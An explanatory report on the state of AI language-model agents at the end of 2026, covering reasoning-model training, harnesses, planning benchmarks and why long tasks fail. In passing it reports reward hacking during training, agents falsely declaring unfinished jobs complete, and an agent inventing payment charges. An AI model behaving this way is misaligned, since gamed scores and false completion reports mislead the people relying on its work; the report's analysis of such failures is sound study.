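# AI agents at the end of 2026: limits of reasoning and planning, the maturity of orchestration platforms, and the outlook to 2028

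## What are language-model agents, and what does it mean to orchestrate them?

A language-model agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ordinary software carries out the actions the model requests and feeds back the results. Companies use agents to fix software bugs, answer customers and research questions on the web. Orchestration means starting agents, dividing a task among them, passing results between them and monitoring what they do.

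### Language models and reasoning models

A language model takes text and continues it. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers, and the model produces new tokens one at a time. Developers train it mainly by having it predict the next token across a very large body of text. Everything the model takes into account at once, including its own output, must fit in a context window of fixed maximum size. A model alone only produces tokens. It cannot edit a file, run a program or recall yesterday's conversation, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out.

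A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced an early one, o1. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI's previous model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer.

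OpenAI gave few details of the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe four months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek gave a model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and had it make 16 attempts at each. A program scored every attempt, by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against test cases. Training then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to a quantity called the advantage:

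advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Although nobody showed the model how to reason, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew longer as it began to check its own work and try other approaches.

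This is reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, where a program can check success. *Tülu 3* (2024) gave the method its usual name, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits it with driving the recent progress of reasoning models.

The method needs a checker, though, and many tasks have none. No program can determine whether a business plan is sensible or a research direction promising. For such tasks, developers can train a second model on human preferences to score the work, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that the model in training can find flaws in a learned scorer. DeepSeek ran into this problem. It used no learned scorers in its reasoning training, and in the final stage it used preference scores for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without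 doing the job better. The version DeepSeek trained only on checkable problems was limited at writing and open-ended questions. Exact checks can also miss errors. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that a solution that passes the available tests has only avoided the failures those tests cover.

### The agent loop

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness, which some developers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that runs the loop, executes tools, manages the context and handles errors. A tool is any action the harness makes available, such as reading a file or searching the web.

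The loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model alternates between thoughts and actions. An action, such as a Wikipedia search, returns an observation. A thought adds text to the context that the model can use later, without changing anything in the outside world. Agents still work this way, according to *SkVM* (2026), which gives Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenClaw as examples of widely used harnesses.

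Suppose a shop's billing program fails a test. The expected total for three items at £1.04 each with 10% off is £2.81, but the program returns £2.82. The owner asks a coding agent to fix it.

| What the model produces | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Assembles the first prompt: instructions, a list of tools, the working folder and the owner's request |
| A request to run the failing test | Runs it and adds the result to the context: expected £2.81, got £2.82 |
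| A request to read the billing file | Reads the file and adds its text |
| A plan: stop rounding each item, round the total once, rerun the tests | Keeps the plan in the context |
| A request to edit the file | Checks permissions and changes the file |
| A request to run every test | Runs them and adds the results: the billing test passes, but a receipt test now fails because the receipt shows a price of £0.936 |
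| A revised plan (exact prices for the sum, rounded prices for display) and a second edit | Changes the file again |
| A request to run every test | Runs them; all pass |
| A message telling the owner what changed | Finds no further tool request and ends the loop |

The model never accesses the file directly. It also doesn't remember the previous step, so the harness resends the accumulated conversation each time, with the latest result at the end. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the context window. Once the conversation passes a certain length, Codex therefore compacts it, replacing it with a shorter substitute. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) makes a similar length check after every tool result.

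The loop normally stops when the model writes a closing message instead of another request, so a model that wrongly reports success can end the job early. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* notes that models asked whether they have finished say yes too often. In the billing example, the tests guard against this. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls it crucial for an agent to get such "ground truth" from its surroundings at each step, and gives automated tests as one reason agents do well at programming. It still calls for human review of the code, since a fix can pass its tests and fit badly with the rest of the system. The reasoning model was also trained with pass-or-fail results of this kind. An agent drafting a business plan would have no such results to guide it, and its model would not have been trained on them for that task.

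How well an agent performs also depends on its harness. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) explains that a harness update can change which tools are available or when the loop ends, and so alter the agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too soon as it neared its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the harness. Such fixes assume that a model cannot do certain things, and a better model can make them out of date. Developers now also train leading models with particular harnesses in the loop, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, which makes it even harder to tell how much of a result is due to the model.

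### Planning and execution

The billing agent made a plan and then had to change it. AI researchers have defined plans precisely since the early 1970s. A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

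*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) illustrates this with a truck that has to deliver a package from Paris to London. Driving has a precondition (the truck is in a city connected to the next one) and an effect (the truck is now in the next city). A valid plan is to load, drive and then unload. Driving before loading is invalid because the package is still in Paris when the truck reaches London.

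A puzzle like this lists every effect in advance, but ordinary work rarely does. The billing agent discovered that its first edit spoiled the receipt only after making the edit and running the tests. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, suggest that making a full plan at the start suits predictable settings, while planning one step, looking at the result and planning again suits uncertain ones. They add that nobody has yet tested this rule cleanly. One study in their survey is evidence against replanning by default. On well-defined data tasks, a full plan that the agent revised only when necessary was as accurate as step-by-step planning and used between a third and a half of the tokens.

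Even with a perfect plan, an agent still has to do the work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. To measure execution alone, they did the planning for the model. They gave it a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, then named one word each turn. The model only had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of the trials.

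Those models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. In a related test that put many steps into a single turn, the reasoning model GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps. So execution can fail even when planning does not, and it can improve separately from planning. A breakdown halfway through a long job does not by itself show that the agent planned badly.

### Long tasks, long contexts and long memories

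In discussions of agents, the word "long" describes several different things, which Chen and colleagues complain researchers routinely confuse. A long-horizon task is one that requires many dependent steps, regardless of how much text it involves. A long context window is a property of the model. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, which keeps information from one step or session available in later ones.

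Any of these can occur without the others. A harness can complete a task of many steps with a small context window by summarising earlier steps, though the summaries may omit a detail that matters later. A model with a very large window may still start each session with no memory of earlier ones. A shopping assistant that stores a customer's shoe size has long-term memory, even though each purchase takes only a few steps.

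A bigger window is therefore a partial remedy at best. Osmani argues that even a window of a million tokens fills up, that performance declines well before it is full, and that no window now in prospect will hold a 24-hour run. To convey what happens between sessions, Osmani borrows an image from Anthropic: a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. Something outside the model has to keep the notes. (The similar term "time horizon" refers to a measure of ability, the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate.)

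### Orchestration

One agent was enough for the billing test. Larger jobs may use several model calls or several agents, and the work has to be divided among them. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which a developer's code fixes the steps in advance, from agents, in which the model directs the process itself. In a workflow, for example, one call might write marketing copy and the next translate it. Workflows are more predictable, while agents suit problems whose steps nobody can list beforehand.

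An agent can also direct other agents. A coordinator breaks a task into parts, gives each part to a subagent and combines the results. It can do this with ordinary tools. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam*, for example, has tools to start, list, wait for and stop subagents, alongside those for reading files and running commands. Dependencies between the parts make this difficult. If a coordinator had given the billing totals to one subagent and the receipts to another, the first subagent's repair would have broken the second one's test, and that information would have had to pass between them.

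An orchestration platform is software for building, running, coordinating and monitoring one or more agents. The line between a platform and a harness is blurred, since *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* counts starting subagents, handing over work and choosing among models as part of the harness. Developers also disagree about how much of this software a job needs. After working with dozens of teams, Anthropic reported that the most successful ones used simple patterns rather than complex frameworks, and advised adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves the outcome.

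### From ReAct to the end of 2026

All this has happened in about four years. In October 2022 Yao and colleagues reported that a model with only one or two worked examples in its prompt beat specially trained systems at a text-based household game by 34 percentage points. In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, which used GPT-4 to break a goal into sub-tasks and work through them unattended. It became famous within weeks but often got stuck repeating the same sub-task. Reasoning models followed in 2024 with o1, and coding agents such as Claude Code and the command-line version of Codex followed in 2025. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first overall, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

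Language models have advanced further than the agents built on them. Chen and colleagues point out that a leading model can solve, in one pass, problems that would have counted as research a few years ago, but the same model may lose track of an earlier decision or declare a half-finished job done when a task takes several hours. This report examines what limits agents, if not the difficulty of any single step, how well orchestration platforms keep them on track, and how fast the limits and the platforms will change by the end of 2028.

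## Can language models reason and plan?

Puzzles with known solutions are the cleanest way to test planning, because the rules are complete, nothing unexpected happens, and a program can check every step of an answer. In 2023, language models failed even small puzzles most of the time. The best models of 2026 do about as well on them as specialised planning software. Models do worse when they have to plan while acting, and they seldom notice when a task has no solution.

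### Blocksworld and PlanBench

The standard test is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges labelled blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, with B beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Clearing A and putting it straight onto B achieves half the goal, but B still has to go onto C, and the hand must take A off again first. The shortest plan builds the tower from the bottom:

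| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A | Hand holds C |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C | All three blocks on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C | B on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A | Hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B | A on B on C |

The Mystery wording comes from *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests by Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023). It changes the words but keeps every rule. The prompt still states what each action requires and does, so both versions are equally easy for software that follows the rules, but the Mystery version is harder for a model that relies on having read about stacking blocks.

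Early models relied on it heavily. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the Mystery ones. The problems were also small. Corrêa and colleagues note that PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The preview version of the reasoning model o1, released in September 2024, did much better. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones, but only 23.6% of larger problems with up to 20 blocks.

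### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each model had to write a complete plan without tools, and a validation program accepted or rejected it. The team compared the models with classical planners, which are programs that search systematically through possible sequences of actions. Each planner had one processor core and 30 minutes per task. The team then replaced every name in the tasks with a random string and ran the models again, a harsher version of the Mystery test.

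| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner, 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner, common baseline) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight renamed domains from their structure alone, and it may have seen similar tasks in training. But it never identified the other four, and in those it solved only 7 fewer tasks after the renaming, the same net loss as in the domains it recognised. Recall of familiar puzzles therefore can't account for most of its score.

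Results also varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner and 44 in Childsnack, where the same pattern of actions repeats many times, and beat every classical planner in both. In Rovers, which involves coordinating several vehicles, it solved 16, while LAMA solved 34. The models also need clusters of specialised chips, whereas a classical planner often finishes within seconds on a single core.

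Some models still plan much worse without familiar words. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed Blocksworld's terms without changing the puzzle. The share of valid plans from the model they tested fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every term renamed. The model never declined a problem, but it produced more malformed and impossible actions.

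A valid plan may also be wasteful. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, checked whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan. They designed Blocksworld tasks in which each block needed for the final tower (a target) starts in a separate stack, and the bottom target already stands on the table. The minimum number of steps then has a simple formula:

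shortest plan = 2 × (total number of blocks lying on top of targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

Removing each obstructing block takes two actions, as does moving each target after the first into place. If three targets have three, one and zero blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 12 actions. Gemini 3 Pro produced plans of the minimum length for some tasks with more than 100 targets, whereas LAMA began to fail or to produce overlong plans at about 25. Gemini was still unreliable, finding a valid plan for about 58% of the tasks in this series and an optimal one for 21%, according to the paper.

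When Bohnet and colleagues put two targets in the same stack, as A and C are in the three-block example, the model succeeded about as often, but its valid plans were 25% to 35% longer than the minimum. Corrêa and colleagues saw in Gemini's reasoning that the model often unstacks everything onto the table and rebuilds from scratch, which is a likely reason for the extra steps. This method always works in Blocksworld and only wastes steps, but it would do more damage in a job where some actions are expensive or irreversible.

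### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known case against reasoning models is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four kinds of puzzle of increasing size. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary language models on the smallest puzzles and clearly better on medium-sized ones, but past a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Close to that size, they also began to write less reasoning, even though much of their token allowance was unused.

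One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. A player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. So each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one:

moves(n) = 2 × moves(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

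The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 7 moves with three disks, 1,023 with ten and 32,767 with fifteen. At roughly ten tokens per move, the fifteen-disk answer would take some 330,000 tokens, about five times the 64,000 that Apple's researchers allowed. Alex Lawsen made this objection within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. In Apple's river-crossing puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three, yet Apple had counted the models' failure to solve these puzzles as an error. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the fifteen-disk solution, they wrote it correctly.

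These replies explain only the failures on the largest puzzles. The models were already failing by ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi, where a full answer takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Familiarity may explain this difference, since the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise and larger river crossings are rare, but output limits and impossible puzzles cannot. Familiarity also weakens the programming test, because a model that writes out a famous algorithm knows that method but may not be able to discover one for a new puzzle.

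Apple's team also found that when the prompt included the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, the models' accuracy still collapsed at nearly the same puzzle size. This suggests that the models fail more at execution than at planning, since a model that gets 99.9% of its moves right will complete the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk puzzle without an error only about 36% of the time.

The problem size at which models collapse has since risen. Within a year, Gemini was solving far larger versions of Blocksworld, one of Apple's four puzzles, and in another domain GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. The collapse is still abrupt, however. Bohnet and colleagues found that as their tasks grew, Gemini 3 Pro went from optimal plans to outright failures without a gradual decline in quality. In between was an unstable stretch where it sometimes produced an optimal plan and sometimes failed. A run of good plans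 is therefore weak evidence that the model will succeed at a slightly larger task.

### Who checks the plan?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and one of PlanBench's creators, argues that language models should propose plans and external checkers should verify them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) describe this design in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The model writes a plan, and the checkers test it against the rules. If the plan fails, they report what is wrong and the model tries again. If the checkers are correct and cover every requirement, any plan that passes is valid, even if the model is unreliable.

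With this loop, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, up from about a third. It solved only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld, because a checker can reject bad plans without supplying a good one. GPT-4 evidently kept failing on the same Blocksworld problems, since 15 independent attempts, each with a one-in-three chance of success, would solve more than 99% of them.

The proposal rested on the theory that language models retrieve something resembling a plan but cannot work out the consequences of actions themselves. If so, asking a model to criticise its own plan should not help much, and early experiments supported this. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) summarises work in which self-criticism made plans worse and sound external checkers made them better. Chen and colleagues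 likewise list as an important negative finding that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence.

Reasoning models have weakened the theory. An external checker scores their attempts during training, and DeepSeek's model learned to check its own work that way. The models Corrêa and colleagues compared had no checker while planning, yet they produced valid plans hundreds of steps long. Bohnet and colleagues found evidence in Gemini's reasoning that it simulates the puzzle by tracking the blocks' positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random strings, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, as one would expect if it were working through the rules rather than recalling an answer.

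Kambhampati's claim that models cannot plan by themselves no longer holds for the leading ones. The engineering advice to check their plans externally holds up much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of the 360 tasks, and the validation program identified which ones. A model's internal checking makes a good plan more likely, but the user needs an external check to know whether a particular plan is good. External checks can also help a lot on messier problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that GPT-4 succeeded 0.6% of the time on TravelPlanner, a test in which a model must plan a trip of several days within a budget and other constraints. Stronger reasoning models raised this to about 10%, and reasoning models with external verifiers to about 65%. Those figures predate the current models, but they show a much bigger gain from external checking than from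 better reasoning alone.

### ARC-AGI-3: planning without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, gives a model none of the rules in advance, unlike Blocksworld, which gives it all of them. It consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. An agent has to find out what its actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones in harder ways. People can solve all of the games. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 more for official evaluations and another 55 for a competition.

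Finishing a level is not enough for a high score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper, compares the number of actions an agent takes with a baseline from human players seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

An agent that needs 40 actions where the human baseline is 20 scores 25% for that level. The formula penalises blind trial and error, and later levels carry more weight.

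In the spring, the leading models scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored far lower, which puzzled the company because the same model had recently proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades.

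OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the official harness, which did not preserve the model's reasoning between moves. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and compacted long conversations, Sol's score rose to 38.3% in OpenAI's own tests. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

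ARC Prize has since tested some models both ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while a "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning. The September scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Scores published | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
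|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the result to the software. Good evidence supports part of this. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% through the adapter, well above its best score on the standard harness. But the adapter contains no knowledge of the games; it gives the model back its own earlier work. On the standard harness, under equal conditions, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so the model itself had improved a great deal in a few weeks.

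ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, written in a shorthand it invented, and used them to track the state of the game and plan moves. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that does something similar with files. Its agents try a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then record what they have confirmed, what they have ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. The system scored 75.56% on the public competition leaderboard using an openly available model on a single graphics card, with no training on the test games.

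This is strong evidence that current models can discover the rules of a small world and plan within them, provided they keep a record of what they have learned. It's less clear how far the skill extends. Marcus (2026), a critic who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, called Astra's use of them a vindication in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but said that nobody yet knew how robust it was. ARC-AGI-3's games are tiny and respond instantly, and losing one has no consequences.

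### Mathematics and the limits that remain

Mathematics is the hardest test of the claim that language models cannot reason, because a model cannot retrieve a proof that does not yet exist. In 2026, models helped find several new proofs, including GPT-5.6 Sol's cycle double cover proof in the summer. Faisal also cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, by the mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Claude, and OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems.

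The claim that language models cannot reason has failed as a prediction about what they can do. A proof of an old conjecture needs a long chain of dependent steps, and one wrong step invalidates it. People can still argue about whether the process inside the model resembles human thought.

Unlike most work, mathematics has an exact statement of the goal and a reliable way to check the answer. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team said the year's lesson was that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. Marcus expected Astra, too, to do best in domains with verifiable answers and to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. The controlled tests here cannot settle whether it has trouble with open-ended tasks, because they all have checkable answers.

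A narrower weakness is that language models can do worse when they act step by step than when they plan in advance. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four language models 50 planning tasks in ordinary language and checked each action against a hidden formal model. In one version, the language model wrote a whole plan before taking any action. In the other, it acted step by step, with tools for inspecting the current state, and a single impossible action ended the attempt. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks by planning in advance, but no agent solved more than 40% by acting, even though an agent could have written the full plan first and then carried it out. Agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most of their failures ended in an action that the rules did not allow.

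The size of that gap may not carry over to the best current agents. At least one of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, is old and small, and real software usually answers an impossible request with an error message, so the agent can try again. But more elaborate prompts or a critic didn't close the gap. Some prompting methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request without a clear benefit, and the choice of model mattered more than the prompts or the agent design.

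Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts. They also almost never gave up on a task that did have a solution; they nearly always assumed that a plan existed. The same team notes that o1-preview had identified only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems in 2024. This is a practical problem for agents at work, because customers ask for refunds that the rules forbid and managers set deadlines that no schedule can meet. An agent that never concludes that a task is impossible will keep trying things.

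None of these tests requires a model to decide which problem is worth solving, either. The ARC Prize Foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 to test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones, and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027.

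## Why do agents fail on long tasks?

A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, and one early mistake can spoil the work that follows. Small error rates add up fast, but simple arithmetic doesn't fully describe real agents, because they repair many of their mistakes and the ones they miss tend to lead to more. Most of the missed mistakes produce no error message.

### Small errors over many steps

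Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and the agent never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and for n steps it is:

chance of success = pⁿ

To find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success drops to some level s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

n = ln s ÷ ln p

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
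|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a single-step test, but it would let a model complete runs ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can seem to be slowing on short tests while the length of task a model can finish is still growing fast.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time. The data came from METR, a research organisation that measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that human time, its success rate declines like a radioactive substance, with a half-life T₅₀:

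chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t ÷ T₅₀)

longest task at success rate p = T₅₀ × (ln p ÷ ln 0.5)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a two-hour task 25% of the time. It could do 19-minute tasks with 80% reliability, but only 52-second tasks with 99% reliability. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%. The formula's prediction of 19 minutes at 80% is within the margin of error.

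Ord dropped the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had added a second number, k, which describes how the risk of failure changes during a task:

chance of success = 0.5^((t ÷ T₅₀)^k)

This is the half-life formula when k is 1, but when k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. On a task four times as long as T₅₀, the half-life formula gives a 6% chance of success, while k = 0.6 gives 20% and k = 0.37 gives 31%. However, a lower k also shortens the tasks an agent can complete with very high reliability. With k = 0.6, the agent with a one-hour T₅₀ reaches 99% only on tasks of about three seconds. Another curve fits the data slightly better and gives much longer 99% limits, so Ord calls those limits deeply uncertain.

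We would expect a falling risk if agents repaired their early mistakes, but it doesn't prove that they do. Ord had already pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern, because the hard tasks cause early failures and leave mostly runs on easy ones.

### One error leads to another

The pⁿ formula also assumes that p stays constant, but in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. Either the growing length of the conversation or the model's own earlier mistakes could have caused the drop. To find out which, the team rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's past answers were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

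Both effects appeared. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was correct. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the team inserted more errors into it. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text with what is most likely to come next, and after a string of wrong answers, another wrong answer becomes more likely.

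Reasoning largely fixed this problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards models for succeeding at the task rather than for predicting likely text. Another is that the software discarded the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started fresh each turn. Today's leading agents run on reasoning models, so this form of the problem may matter less than it did.

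Mistakes still come in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, command-line work and biological data analysis, with Claude, GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. In the software and command-line runs, where every step had a label, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong.

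Self-conditioning is not necessarily the cause. In the running-total test, a wrong answer was only text, but an agent that damages a file has to work with the damaged file from then on. Harder tasks also produce more mistakes of every kind. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that errors do not occur at random, so task difficulty may explain part of the pattern in studies that only observe agents.

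### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The main objection to pⁿ is that agents can fix their mistakes. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined successful runs on 36 command-line tasks. In 39% to 44% of them, depending on the agent's training, the agent diagnosed and repaired an error. Those runs would all count as failures under the formula.

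*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds repair to the calculation. It treats a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. In its illustration, each clean step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each contaminated step has a 5% chance of making the run fail. The outcome then depends mainly on how often the agent finds and repairs the error. With no repair, 11% of runs get through 100 steps without failing. A 10% chance of repair at each contaminated step raises that to 44%, and a 50% chance raises it to 77%, even though the agent makes new mistakes at the same rate.

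In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the agent solved the task after a first mistake only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of cases it never detected the mistake. The study counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from any path to a solution, so agents probably repair a larger share of their everyday errors.

Feedback from the environment made a large difference. Software-engineering agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed the errors. Agents on command-line tasks noticed more of their mistakes but got less help from the environment and stayed stuck. *ASIWorld* (2026), which places agents in a simulated survival world, found a similar contrast. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit problems such as hunger or a rejected building site, sometimes after much trial and error.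 They were worse at preparing in advance and at remembering details when no error message prompted them.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested recovery from silent mistakes more directly in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. They collected 619 failed runs by six models on office-style computer tasks that took more than 60 steps on average. For each failure, they found the decisive mistake, replayed the run to a chosen point after it, and let the same model take over. In one run, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment records and invented charges instead. Fifty steps later, the false charges were in both a saved memo and a draft post, so correcting the post would not have fixed the memo.

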